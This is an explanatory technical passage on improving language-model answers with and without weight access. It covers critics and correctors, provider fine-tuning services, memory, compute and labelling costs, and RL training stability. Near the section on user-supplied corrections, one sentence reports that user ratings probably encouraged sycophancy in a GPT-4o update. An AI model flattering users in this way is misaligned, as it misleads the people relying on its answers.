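Methods that train a model on its own outputs all change its weights, and only the provider of a closed model can do that. Customers send prompts and receive answers, though some providers also sell limited kinds of training. A customer's options for improving the answers depend on their level of access.

| Access | What the developer gets | Methods it allows |
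|---|---|---|
| Text in and out | Answers to prompts | Best-of-n; a separate corrector or critic |
| Token probabilities | Also the probabilities of likely next tokens | The residual aligner |
| A provider's fine-tuning service | Training jobs that the provider runs | SFT on corrections, DPO or reinforcement learning, if the provider offers them |
| Full weights | The model itself | All of these, plus self-distillation, correctors built as adapters, and any new method |

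Any method that uses the answering model only to produce drafts can work from its text output alone. A developer can use best-of-n with a reward model, or pay people to correct the drafts and train a corrector on the results. Ji and colleagues point out that Aligner doesn't need the upstream model's parameters in training or in use.

A developer who can see the upstream model's token probabilities can in principle use the residual aligner, but only with a small model that shares the upstream model's vocabulary.

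### Why the policy update needs the weights

RLHF learns by trial and error, so it might seem that text access would be enough. Sampling answers and scoring them does require only text, but updating the policy requires more. If we leave out the KL penalty, the gradient of the average reward is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\bigl[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\bigr]$$

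The reward r is only a multiplier here. The training software needs only its value, so the scorer can be a closed model, a program or a person. The other factor, ∇ log π, is the gradient of the sampled answer's log-probability. This gradient contains one number for every weight in the answering model.

Token probabilities don't provide those numbers. Suppose an API reports that the model gives "4" a probability of 0.2 in the paracetamol answer. A developer can work out from this that training should push the raw score for "4" up with a strength of 0.8. But to find out how each weight affects that score, the software has to trace the push back through every layer, which requires the weights and the intermediate results of the calculation. It then has to change the weights, which an API that only returns answers doesn't allow.

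RLHF, SFT and DPO all need access to the answering model's weights, because all three train it using the gradient of its log-probabilities with respect to those weights. Supervised correction can do without that access only if a separate model corrects the outputs.

| Method | Direction in which one example moves the weights |
|---|---|
| SFT on a correction y* | ∇ log π(y*) |
| RLHF, for a sampled answer y with advantage A | A ∇ log π(y) |
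| DPO, for a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l | βp [∇ log π(y_w) − ∇ log π(y_l)] |

In the last row, p is the probability that DPO's implicit rewards currently assign to the opposite preference. All of these methods require the developer to compute ∇ log π.

The way to avoid needing the answering model's weights is to put the learning in a second model. This choice is independent of the training signal:

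| | Learns from target texts | Learns from a reward |
|---|---|---|
| **The answering model learns** | SFT on corrections | RLHF |
| **A second model learns** | Aligner | RL4F |

To work without access to the original model's weights, a corrector also has to run separately from that model. The adapters that Campbell and colleagues use as correctors run inside the original model, so outsiders can add them only to open-weight models.

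### A critic trained by reinforcement learning

*RL4F* (Akyürek, Akyürek et al., 2023) used reinforcement learning to improve GPT-3's answers without changing GPT-3's weights. It trained a 770-million-parameter critic based on the open model T5-large. GPT-3 was more than 200 times as large and available only through OpenAI's API.

GPT-3 first drafts an answer. The critic reads the task and the draft and writes a critique in ordinary English. GPT-3 then revises the draft with the critique in its prompt, and a program compares the revision with a known good answer to calculate the reward.

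The critic first went through SFT on example critiques, then trained with PPO. If φ stands for the critic's weights, c for its critique and ŷ for the draft, the basic gradient is

$$\nabla_\phi J = \mathbb{E}\bigl[R\,\nabla_\phi \log p_\phi(c \mid x, \hat{y})\bigr]$$

GPT-3 affects only R, the reward for the revised answer, so training the critic doesn't require GPT-3's gradients. Suppose the critic reads the reply with the 8-gram paracetamol dose and samples two critiques, "The daily limit is wrong" and "The tone is too formal." If GPT-3 corrects the dose only when given the first critique, that critique gets the higher reward, and PPO makes the critic more likely to produce it.

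The three tasks were planning everyday activities, such as putting soap in a dishwasher, with only 253 training examples; summarising passages to answer a question; and sorting 3 to 12 words alphabetically. The first two columns of the table give ROUGE-L scores against a reference answer, and the last gives the percentage of lists in exactly the right order.

| Source of the critique | Plans | Summaries | Sorted lists |
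|---|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-3's first answer) | not reported | not reported | 63.7 |
| The fixed request "Improve the answer." | 15.5 | 50.9 | 65.9 |
| Critic after SFT only | 18.5 | 50.7 | 38.9 |
| Critic after SFT and PPO (RL4F) | 21.3 | 52.6 | 66.1 |
| Reference critiques | 39.1 | 55.8 | 75.9 |

PPO improved the critic on every task, most of all on sorting. For sorting, the critic had first learned from artificially scrambled lists, whose errors weren't necessarily the ones GPT-3 made, and its critiques led GPT-3 to introduce errors into correct lists. PPO fixed this because it trained the critic on how GPT-3 responded to critiques of its own drafts.

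The gain over asking GPT-3 to improve its answer is much smaller. On sorting, it is about two lists in a thousand. Repeated rounds of critique corrected up to seven more lists, whereas repeated requests to improve corrected none and sometimes scrambled a correct list. On plans, RL4F closed about a quarter of the gap between the plain request and the reference critiques. ROUGE-L was also part of the reward on plans and summaries, which favours RL4F. The advantage on plans remained on BLEURT, a learned similarity measure that wasn't part of the reward, but the scores for summaries were almost equal, at 0.10 and 0.09.

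*RL4F* shows that reinforcement learning can improve a closed model's answers through text alone, but not that the improvement is large. The method isn't RLHF, because the reward came from reference answers. A reward model trained on people's comparisons could replace those answers without any other change to the method.

Scheurer et al. and Akyürek et al. both found that only the largest GPT-3 model could revise its answers from a critique. Newer models have less difficulty with this, and even Llama 3.1 8B used critiques well in Song et al.'s 2026 experiments.

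### Tuning a closed model through its provider

A fine-tuning service lets customers change a closed model without seeing its weights. They upload examples or a way to score answers, the provider computes the gradients and updates the weights, and the customers use the resulting model through an API.

OpenAI is withdrawing its self-serve fine-tuning service. On 7 May 2026 it stopped new customers from training models, and on 2 July it excluded organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers won't be able to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. In August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model optimization*, the service covered SFT and DPO for the GPT-4.1 family and reinforcement learning for o4-mini, a reasoning model.

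Customers can keep using a fine-tuned model only until OpenAI retires the model it is based on. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini shut down on 14 January 2027, so versions trained in the last days of the service will work for little more than a week.

Google still offers supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning for some of its closed Gemini models. Supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash became generally available on 20 November 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. In *About preference tuning for Gemini models*, Google Cloud recommends supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers before training on preference pairs. In August 2026, its *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* listed Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

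Amazon Bedrock offers reinforcement learning for Amazon's own closed model Nova 2 Lite, as AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* explains. In November 2024, Bedrock was also the only fully managed service for fine-tuning Anthropic's Claude models, according to AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024). The offer covered Claude 3 Haiku, then Anthropic's most compact model. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, the model lost its active status in most regions on 10 March 2026, which ended new fine-tuning jobs there. Amazon removed it from those regions six months later.

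Providers call the reinforcement learning option "reinforcement fine-tuning", but it isn't necessarily RLHF. In an example from OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, half the score comes from checking whether a yes-or-no answer matches the known answer, and half from GPT-4o grading the explanation. Google accepts custom reward functions, so a customer could apparently train a reward model on human comparisons and use it as the scorer, which would be RLHF on a closed model, with Google running the policy update.

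The provider still controls much of the process. A customer can submit the pharmacist's correction as an SFT target, or pair it with the original answer for DPO, but can't write a new loss function, so methods such as self-distillation are possible only if the provider adds them. OpenAI lets customers set β between 0 and 2, according to its DPO guide, but it tests each fine-tuned model in 13 safety categories and blocks the model if it fails too many examples in any of them.

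### Hosted training for open-weight models

A developer who uses a hosted service to train an open-weight model can still download the original weights to try a method that the service doesn't offer. Amazon's SageMaker AI added twelve such models in March 2026, the largest of them OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The service offers SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning for these models, and customers don't have to manage servers, according to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026).

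In June, SageMaker AI added reinforcement learning for agents. According to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI launches multi-turn reinforcement learning for AI agent model customization* (2026), the model trains in the customer's own environment and the reward covers the whole sequence of decisions in a task, so customers can train an agent on its actions as well as its final text.

Developers who want to run training on their own machines can use software with a similar interface. Google's *Introducing OpenRL* (2026) presents a research preview of a fine-tuning API that runs on a developer's own computing cluster.

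### What correction from outside can't fix

A separate corrector changes what users read but leaves the upstream model as it was. If a hospital's website passes every answer through a corrector, its visitors may always see the right dose of paracetamol. Another team that calls the same model directly will still get a wrong dose, such as "8 grams", as often as before. Even on the website, the developer has to put the corrected answer into the conversation history, or the model may base its next reply on the wrong dose.

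The problem is more serious when the model is an agent that takes actions. Suppose an agent ordering medicine for a hospital ward relies on the wrong dose and buys twice as much as the ward needs. A corrector that sees only the final report can make it clearer or point out the mistake, but the order has already gone through. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, DeepSeek V4 Pro rewrote agents' reports but likewise could not undo the agents' actions.

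A corrector must check each action before the agent's software carries it out to prevent such mistakes. A developer with text access can arrange this if their own software executes the actions. If the provider's system executes them, the corrector may see them too late. Training the agent's model can make a bad order less likely, but it can't reverse one either.

A separate corrector has an advantage when a provider retires a model. OpenAI's customers will lose their fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1, but a developer who owns a corrector can try it with the next model.

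Ji and colleagues suggest using the corrected answers as preference data to train the upstream model. The model could then keep the improvement without the corrector, but training it requires access to its weights, which Aligner was designed not to need.

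## Cost in computation and human work

A developer who has the upstream model's weights can train the model directly, but training a small corrector may still take fewer resources. Ji and colleagues claim that for an upstream model with 70 billion parameters, RLHF takes 22.5 times the training resources of their 7-billion-parameter corrector, Aligner, and DPO takes 11.25 times.

### Memory needed for training

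These ratios probably compare memory use. The following reconstruction gives both exactly if all four models in RLHF are the same size, as Ji and colleagues assume.

Training with Adam, the usual algorithm for updating weights, takes 16 bytes of memory per weight in the common set-up that *ZeRO* (2019) itemised. The weight and its gradient take 2 bytes each, a more precise copy of the weight takes 4, and running averages of the gradient and of its square take 4 each. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses the same count. A frozen model needs only its weights, at 2 bytes each.

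A 70-billion-parameter model therefore takes 1,120 GB of memory if it is being trained and 140 GB if it is frozen. The last column of the table applies if developers train only LoRA adapters, with 1% as many parameters as the model.

| Training run | Trained | Frozen | Memory | Relative to the corrector | Memory with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with PPO, 70B | Policy, critic | Reward model, reference model | 2,520 GB | 22.5 | 164 GB |
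| RLHF with GRPO, 70B | Policy | Reward model, reference model | 1,400 GB | 12.5 | 153 GB |
| DPO, 70B | Policy | Reference model | 1,260 GB | 11.25 | 151 GB |
| SFT, 70B | Policy | None | 1,120 GB | 10 | 151 GB |
| Corrector, 7B | Corrector | None | 112 GB | 1 | 15 GB |

The same calculation for a 7-billion-parameter upstream model gives 2.25 for RLHF and 1.125 for DPO, the same ratios that Ji and colleagues report. Counting trained parameters instead would give 20 and 10 for the larger model, so memory explains the reported ratios better, although Ji and colleagues describe them in the introduction as concerning "training parameters".

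The table also shows that most of the saving comes from the corrector's smaller size. SFT of the 70-billion-parameter model takes 10 times as much memory as training the corrector, because the model is 10 times as large. RLHF takes only 2.25 times as much memory as SFT, and DPO 1.125 times as much. A developer who trained a corrector with 70 billion parameters would save no memory compared with SFT.

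Assuming equal model sizes can also overstate how much memory RLHF needs. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters. Its largest policy had 175 billion. The critic usually starts as a copy of the reward model, so it can be small too. RLHF on a 70-billion-parameter policy, with a reward model and a critic of 6 billion parameters each, would take 1,368 GB, or 12.2 times the corrector's memory.

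GRPO saves more memory by removing the critic. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, puts the saving at close to half of a run's memory, and in the table it is 44%. If a program checks the answers, the run doesn't need a reward model either, and total memory falls to 1,260 GB, the same as for DPO.

Adapters save the most computing resources. *Efficient RLHF* (2023) tested PPO only with adapters because training all the weights required too many resources. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) describes how to fit all four models into one. The GPUs hold a single copy of the SFT model, which serves as the reference. The policy, critic and reward model are each a set of adapters and an output layer added to that copy.

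With adapters, RLHF on the 70-billion-parameter model needs only about one and a half times the memory of fully training the 7-billion-parameter corrector. If the corrector also uses adapters, RLHF needs about 11 times as much memory as the corrector, almost entirely because of the difference in model size. Adapters save much less computation than memory because every token still passes through all of the original weights.

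These sums leave out the intermediate results that training keeps for each token. *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that freezing a 4-billion-parameter critic spread over eight GPUs saved 9.4 GB per GPU. The 16-byte and 2-byte rule predicts a saving of 7.0 GB, and the paper attributes the difference to intermediate results.

In practice, memory determines the minimum number of GPUs. With 80 GB GPUs, holding the weights and their training data would take at least 32 GPUs for the full RLHF run in the table, 14 for SFT and 2 for the corrector.

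### Computation needed for training

The cost also depends on how long a run takes. Processing one token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and training on it takes about 6, according to Li and colleagues. In *ReaL* (2024), a paper on faster RLHF software, each round of PPO involves six model calls. Four of them (writing the answers, scoring them, predicting their rewards and computing the reference probabilities) take about 2 operations per parameter each. The other two, updating the policy and updating the critic, take about 6 each. If the models are the same size, the total is about 20 operations per parameter for each token, compared with about 6 for SFT. GRPO with a reward model needs about 12, but it usually samples more answers to each prompt.

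The corrector's advantage over SFT is smaller in computation than in memory, because the corrector has to read the draft as well as the question. With a 100-token question, a 400-token draft and a 400-token correction, the corrector trains on 900 tokens per example, while SFT on the same correction uses 500. SFT of a model 10 times the corrector's size therefore needs 5.6 times as much computation as training the corrector.

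The next table estimates the cost of a whole run with answers of this length. The corrector, SFT and DPO each make three passes over 50,000 examples, as in Ji and colleagues' experiments. RLHF trains a reward model on 50,000 comparisons and then, like InstructGPT, samples 256,000 answers. The estimates use an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour and an assumed speed of 6 × 10¹³ operations per second per GPU, the average for Li and colleagues' A100s over a PPO step.

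| Training run | Operations | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrector, 7B | 5.7 × 10¹⁸ | 26 | $50 |
| SFT, 70B | 3.2 × 10¹⁹ | 146 | $290 |
| DPO, 70B | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ | 390 | $780 |
| RLHF with PPO, 70B | 2.0 × 10²⁰ | 930 | $1,900 |

RLHF comes out at 35 times the cost of the corrector, but that ratio depends heavily on how many answers the policy samples. An RLHF run a quarter as long would cost about a third as much. These figures cover only one successful run, and developers rarely get the settings right the first time.

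*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the largest InstructGPT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days to train with SFT and 60 with PPO. A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a whole day. PPO thus took about 12 times as much computation as SFT, but together they took less than 2% of the 3,640 petaflop/s-days used to pretrain GPT-3. The reward model was much smaller, so it probably added little.

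### Time spent generating answers

Unlike SFT and offline DPO, reinforcement learning spends part of each training step generating new answers with the policy. In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) cite earlier measurements in which generation took about 70%, 85% and over 90% of each step's time. In their own tests it took 49%, or 58% with longer reasoning. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports an average of 64% for a model with 7 billion parameters.

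In Li and colleagues' PPO run, generation took only 31% of the step, or 181 of 582 seconds, partly because they also trained a critic, which lengthened the rest of the step. Without the critic's predictions and updates, generation would have taken 46%. All these measurements come from reasoning tasks or other work with fairly long answers, so RLHF on short replies might spend a smaller share of its time generating.

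A few long answers cause much of the waiting. In one step that *EfficientRollout* describes, Llama 3.1 8B finished half of its answers within 10 seconds and 99% within 30, but the last one took 123 seconds. The GPUs spent about three-quarters of that time on the last 1% of the answers. Developers can let training continue while the long answers finish, but the policy then learns from answers that an older version of it generated.

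Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on maths problems for 300 steps, with 1,024 answers per step and an average of almost 3,800 tokens per answer, including the question. This took 388 hours of GPU time, or about $780 at the same assumed price. The run needed no reward model, because a program checked the answers, and no reference model, because there was no KL penalty. RLHF with both models would have cost more.

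One method reuses a trained critic as a frozen reward model, which reduced the computation per run by 107 GPU-hours, to 281. Training the critic took 939 GPU-hours, including validation, so it would take nine runs to save as much computation as the training used. However, the same preparation also produced the policy from which all the runs started.

### The running cost of a corrector

A fine-tuned model costs no more to run than the original if its answers stay the same length. A corrector adds work to every query. Suppose a user sends a 100-token prompt and a 70-billion-parameter model replies with 400 tokens. The corrector reads the prompt and the reply, then writes 400 tokens of its own. At 2 operations per parameter for each token, its share of the extra work is

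$$\frac{2 \times 7 \times (100 + 400 + 400)}{2 \times 70 \times (100 + 400)} = \frac{12.6}{70} = 18\%$$

where the parameters are in billions and the results are in trillions of operations. The corrector does this work even if it only copies the answer. If it makes the answer 60% longer, as Aligner-7B did with GPT-4's answers on average, the extra computation rises to 23%. Behind a model of its own size, the same corrector would add 180%.

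Waiting for a complete draft and then a rewrite can be a bigger problem than the computation. Ji and colleagues found that Aligner ran at about the same speed as a chat model of the same size. They consider the extra time tolerable and suggest reducing it by using correctors with as few as 0.5 billion parameters.

The adapters that Campbell and colleagues use as correctors avoid rereading the conversation, but the large model has to write the correction itself, which would increase computation by about 80% in this example. If the router sent one answer in twenty for correction, the average increase would be 4%, plus a small amount for routing. For rare problems, this would take less computation than running a 7-billion-parameter corrector on every answer.

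Since a corrector is cheaper to train but costs more to run, there is a number of queries at which training the upstream model becomes cheaper. If U is the cost of training the upstream model, C is the cost of training the corrector and c is the corrector's cost per query, that number is

$$N = \frac{U - C}{c}$$

With the operation counts from the table, SFT breaks even after (3.15 × 10¹⁹ − 0.57 × 10¹⁹) / (1.26 × 10¹³), or about 2 million queries. DPO breaks even after about 6 million, and RLHF after about 15 million. At 100,000 queries a day, that is three weeks for SFT, two months for DPO and five months for RLHF.

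SFT would probably break even sooner in GPU time, because generating text uses GPUs less efficiently than training does. In Li and colleagues' run, each GPU did about 7 × 10¹³ operations per second while updating the policy, but only about 2 × 10¹³ while generating answers. An operation by the corrector can therefore take more GPU time than one in training.

Repeated training favours the corrector. If the developer needs ten trial runs to find good settings for RLHF, U is ten times as large, and the break-even point moves to about 160 million queries. A developer who replaces the upstream model every few months incurs U each time, while the old corrector might still work with the new model. The calculation also assumes that both methods improve the answers equally.

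### The time and price of human work

In small fine-tuning runs, human labels can cost far more than the training. In *Balancing the Budget* (2025), fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B with adapters on 10,000 examples took about an hour on hardware that cost $1.75 an hour. That is less than 0.02 cents per example, although the paper gives an even lower figure, apparently by mistake. The paper cites an estimate of $0.50 to $1 per human label, which is roughly 3,000 to 6,000 times the training cost per example.

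For 50,000 labels, that comes to $25,000 to $50,000, compared with about $1,900 for the RLHF run in the table and $50 for the corrector. If people write the labels, the number of labels and the time each takes affect the total cost much more than the choice of training algorithm does.

Comparing two answers can be slow. CH-Wang and colleagues gave annotators a difficult question, a source document and two long answers. Choosing the better answer took an average of 419 seconds, or about 7 minutes. When annotators also marked what they liked and disliked and explained why, it took 455 seconds, only 9% longer, because they had to read both answers closely in any case.

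An ordinary comparison gives one preference pair. Spending those extra 36 seconds rewriting the disliked passages raises that to about ten. Based on Elo scores from human judges, the model trained on the rewrites would beat the one trained on ordinary comparisons about 73% of the time. With only 263 judgements for seven models, the true figure could be between just over 50% and about 80%.

These annotators pointed out problems but didn't fix them. *Correct Me If You Can* (2020), a study of machine translation, found that correcting a translation took 0.6 keystrokes or mouse actions per character, while marking the errors took 0.03, a twentieth as many. Typing a sentence from scratch takes about one keystroke per character, so correcting saved only about two-fifths of the typing. Drafts from current models usually need fewer changes. The pharmacist in the paracetamol example has to change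 just one character, but still has to read the whole reply and know the right dose.

Writing an answer from scratch, called a demonstration, takes more work than comparing answers. A 400-token answer is about 300 words, which would take 7 or 8 minutes to type at 40 words a minute, without any time for thinking or checking facts. By this rough estimate, a demonstration takes at least as long as one of CH-Wang and colleagues' comparisons. A light correction could take less time than either, since the annotator reads only one answer and types very little.

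The price of human work depends on who does it. Ji and colleagues employed 28 annotators in Beijing at about $8 to $9 an hour. At those wages, a 7-minute comparison costs about $1. A pharmacist who earned $60 an hour would cost $7 for the same time. In a field like medicine, a less qualified annotator could notice that an answer looks wrong but not know how to fix it, so developers may need to pay an expert for corrections.

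Disagreement between annotators adds to the work of collecting comparisons. CH-Wang and colleagues measured agreement at 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If each answer wins about half the time, two annotators agree on roughly 73% of pairs, about the same rate as OpenAI's labellers.

Paying for more labels can reduce this noise. Suppose one answer in each pair really is better and annotators make independent mistakes. For two of them to agree 73% of the time, each must be right about 84% of the time. A majority vote of three would then be right about 93% of the time, at three times the price. Voting doesn't help if people disagree because they want different things.

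Agreement is harder to measure for corrections because people can fix the same answer in different ways. In CH-Wang and colleagues' study, annotators almost never marked exactly the same passages, though this may not mean they disagreed, because nobody had asked them to mark every fault. Developers can't simply take a majority vote on corrections, so checking their quality may require another person to read them.

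### When models or users supply the corrections

According to *Balancing the Budget*, a model can label an example for $0.001 to $0.01, which is 50 to 1,000 times less than a human label costs. At that rate, 50,000 corrections would cost $50 to $500, although long rewrites by a leading model could cost more. With labeling this cheap, training would again be a large part of the total cost, so the corrector's smaller size would matter more.

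Models can also make the comparisons used in RLHF, so this doesn't by itself favour corrections. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* cites work by Lee and colleagues in which training on a model's preferences worked about as well as training on people's. Written feedback can also reduce the number of human judgements needed. In Ye and Benton's experiments, a few critiques replaced many scores.

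Users' edits and ratings are free to collect. However, many edits aren't suitable for training until a strong model has filtered them, as Jeong and colleagues found with clinical notes, and ratings can encourage sycophancy, as they probably did in the GPT-4o update.

### Parts to build and tune

Engineers' time is harder to price than GPU time, but we can count what they have to build. The table leaves out the SFT that usually comes before DPO and RLHF.

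| Method | Models used in training | Training stages | Generates answers during training | Models that serve users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on corrections | 1 | 1 | No | 1 |
| DPO | 2 | 1 | No | 1 |
| RLHF with GRPO | 3 | 2 | Yes | 1 |
| RLHF with PPO | 4 | 2 | Yes | 1 |
| Separate corrector | 1 | 1, plus an optional warm-up | No | 2 |

A corrector is almost as simple to train as an SFT model. Ji and colleagues changed only one line of ordinary SFT code, to add the draft to the prompt alongside the question. DPO adds a reference model and the coefficient β.

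Ji and colleagues list at least eleven settings for PPO that SFT doesn't have. Three set the critic's learning rate, how that rate changes during training, and the critic's weight decay, which keeps its weights from growing too large. Three more are clipping limits, and the others include the KL coefficient and the amount of pretraining text mixed into training. The reward model has its own settings, and a mistake in them may not be noticeable until the policy trains on its scores.

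Reinforcement learning also needs fast software for generating answers, and engineers have to copy the new weights into it after each update. Gholipour and colleagues point out that the generation software and the training software can give slightly different probabilities for the same token even with identical weights, which distorts the update.

Toolkits hide some of this work. With AlignTune (Lyngkhoi, Chawla and colleagues, 2026), a user can start an SFT run with three lines of Python. But for RLHF, the user has to choose a model to become the reward model, define the reward functions, use them to label training examples, train the reward model and connect it to PPO.

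Loading Unsloth, a popular package for faster training, immediately changes a shared software library. With any of these methods, two runs with the same settings can therefore train differently if they load their packages in a different order. Lyngkhoi and colleagues block these changes in the toolkit unless the user has chosen Unsloth.

Tuning can require many runs. Li and colleagues' study of what made PPO unstable covered 74 runs. If each had used as many GPU-hours as their main PPO run, the total would have been almost 29,000, although many may have been much shorter.

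With a separate corrector, more of the engineering comes after training. Developers have to keep two models running, and an update to the upstream model can change its drafts and make the corrector less useful. Campbell and colleagues note that correctors for different harms may also need a separate detector for each harm, unless they have a router like theirs.

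## Training stability

Reinforcement learning has long had a reputation for failing more often than supervised training, and every failed run adds to the cost of training. Testing whether that reputation is deserved requires a measure of stability.

### What counts as stable

A random seed determines the random parts of a training run, such as the order of the examples and which answers the model samples. If a method is stable, runs that differ only in their seed should produce similar results. Three projects checked this. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) used DPO to train Qwen3-4B to explain its own internal activations. *MLToolBench* (2026) used reinforcement learning on a 35-billion-parameter agent that does machine-learning work, and *QLPO* (2026) used GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model.

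| Training | Seeds | Measure | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 5 | Gain in explanation score | 0.089 | 0.010 |
| Reinforcement learning, agent | 3 | Tasks solved | 47.9% | 1.0 points |
| GRPO | 3 | Accuracy | 68.7% | 0.5 points |
| GRPO, same runs | 3 | Answer length | 9,256 tokens | 1,076 tokens |

The scores hardly varied in any of the three, but the GRPO runs reached almost the same accuracy with answers of quite different lengths. A developer who looked only at accuracy would miss this difference.

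In this section, a training run collapses if its reward or a benchmark score drops sharply and stays down. A method is sensitive to its settings if a modest change, such as doubling the learning rate, is enough to cause a collapse. Testing a few random seeds can't rule out rare failures. If one run in five collapses, three runs will all succeed about half the time.

Developers also watch for drift while a run is in progress. They track KL divergence from the reference model, answer length and entropy, which measures how undecided the model is about the next token:

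$$H = -\sum_{v} \pi(v)\,\log \pi(v)$$

If the model gives "8" a probability of 0.6, "4" a probability of 0.2 and one other token 0.2, the entropy is 0.95. If training changes these probabilities to 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05, the entropy falls to 0.39. Some decline is normal during learning, but if entropy falls close to zero, the sampled answers all look alike and there are no different answers for reinforcement learning to compare. In Lanchantin and colleagues' maths runs, entropy fell steeply with both GRPO and online DPO while the average answer length stayed steady. They added a loss term to keep entropy up but found it hard to make this work reliably.

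### Where PPO's instability comes from

The reward model gives one score to a whole answer, and PPO relies on the critic to estimate how much each token contributed to it. According to *S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), when the critic is poor, most tokens in an answer get an advantage with the same sign, so the update moves their probabilities in the same direction, whether or not they affected the score. These changes add up, so long answers tend to affect the weights more than short ones. Dividing by answer length can counter this, but Lanchantin and colleagues found GRPO less stable with this division, possibly because it favours short answers.

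The critic also has to keep up with a changing policy. Suppose the policy's average score has risen from 0 to 2 but the critic still predicts 0. An answer that scores 1 is now worse than average, yet its tokens get an advantage of about 1 and become more likely. Over a very large sample this error would cancel out, because better answers are reinforced even more strongly. A real batch has only a few answers to each prompt, so the lag adds noise.

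Then there is the data. In supervised training, a bad update leaves the dataset as it was, and the next batch of target answers can undo the damage. In reinforcement learning the policy writes the next batch. If a bad update makes its answers ramble, it goes on to train on rambling answers, which the reward model may never have learned to score. (Over-optimisation is a separate problem, because it can happen in a perfectly stable run.)

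### PPO's measured behaviour

Chen and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B with PPO and a 2-billion-parameter reward model on the HH-RLHF dataset. They compared plain PPO with their method, S2T, which splits the reward among the sentences of an answer. S2T deletes a word from a sentence, scores the answer again, and uses the change in score to estimate how much that sentence contributed. A small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens, within fixed limits. The extra scoring raised the time per step from 11.7 to 21.2 seconds.

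The table gives averages for the first thousand steps and for steps 5,000 to 6,000. Chen and colleagues treat lower values as more stable.

| Measure | Plain PPO, early | S2T, early | Plain PPO, late | S2T, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the PPO objective between checkpoints | 0.0113 | 0.0010 | 0.0111 | 0.0072 |
| KL divergence from the reference model | 0.0041 | 0.0042 | 0.0052 | 0.0084 |
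| Variance of rewards within a batch | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Variance of entropy over time | 3.12 | 2.85 | 2.95 | 2.85 |

S2T made the objective much smoother early in training and somewhat smoother later. But by the end it had drifted further than plain PPO and its rewards were more spread out, so which method looks more stable depends on the measure.

It is also hard to tell how much these differences depend on the seed. Chen and colleagues average over three seeds and give a spread for each average. For S2T's early change in the objective, the spread is almost 13 times the average, but the standard deviation of three non-negative numbers can't be more than 1.73 times their mean. The spreads therefore probably describe variation between checkpoints, not between seeds.

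In stress tests that raised the learning rate from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to as much as 1 × 10⁻⁵, plain PPO kept its KL divergence under control for the 500 steps examined. Methods that divided the reward freely among individual tokens did worse. In one run at the highest rate, two such methods drifted further and further from the reference model while their reward fell below zero and stayed there for much of the run.

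Chen and colleagues conclude that instability is built into RLHF because a single score has to guide every token. But they don't report plain PPO collapsing at any setting. I think their experiments better support the narrower claim that dividing a noisy score too finely makes training less stable.

### Rounding errors that can ruin a run

Some failures come from the implementation rather than the algorithm. Training often uses bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that can store log-probabilities between −4 and −8 only in steps of about 0.03. PPO's ratio ρ depends on the difference between two log-probabilities. If an update moves one from −5.00 to −4.99, the computed ratio is still exactly 1, and a slightly larger change makes it jump to 1.03. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) recommends 32-bit numbers throughout PPO for this reason. It also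 describes a bug in which the software marks LoRA adapters as fixed when PPO starts, so training never updates them. Merging the old adapter into the model's weights and starting a new one fixes this.

A subtler problem is that the sampling and training software compute different probabilities for the same token. Computers round after each addition, so the result depends on the order of the additions. That order differs between programs and can change with the number of answers in a batch.

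*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tested whether a mismatch between the sampling and training programs matters by building a sampling program, VeXact, that matches the training program exactly. The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on maths with a basic policy-gradient method, changing only the sampling software between runs. With ordinary sampling software, the training reward began to fall after step 280, from 0.57 to 0.26, and the score on competition problems dropped from 0.29 to 0.07. With VeXact, the reward reached 0.75 and the competition score reached 0.53.

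Training can become unstable without the usual warning signs. In a GRPO run on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over the first 650 steps, while the KL estimates stayed close to those of the stable run, which used VeXact. The reward later recovered in part and then collapsed to almost zero. In the VeXact run, it stayed around 0.93. Two more seeds gave the same pattern.

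Developers who can't match the two programs exactly can reweight each token by k = p/q, where p is its probability in the training program and q its probability in the sampling program. The trouble is that k is occasionally enormous. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show why by writing the disagreement as a difference in log-odds, ε:

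$$\varepsilon = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad k = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

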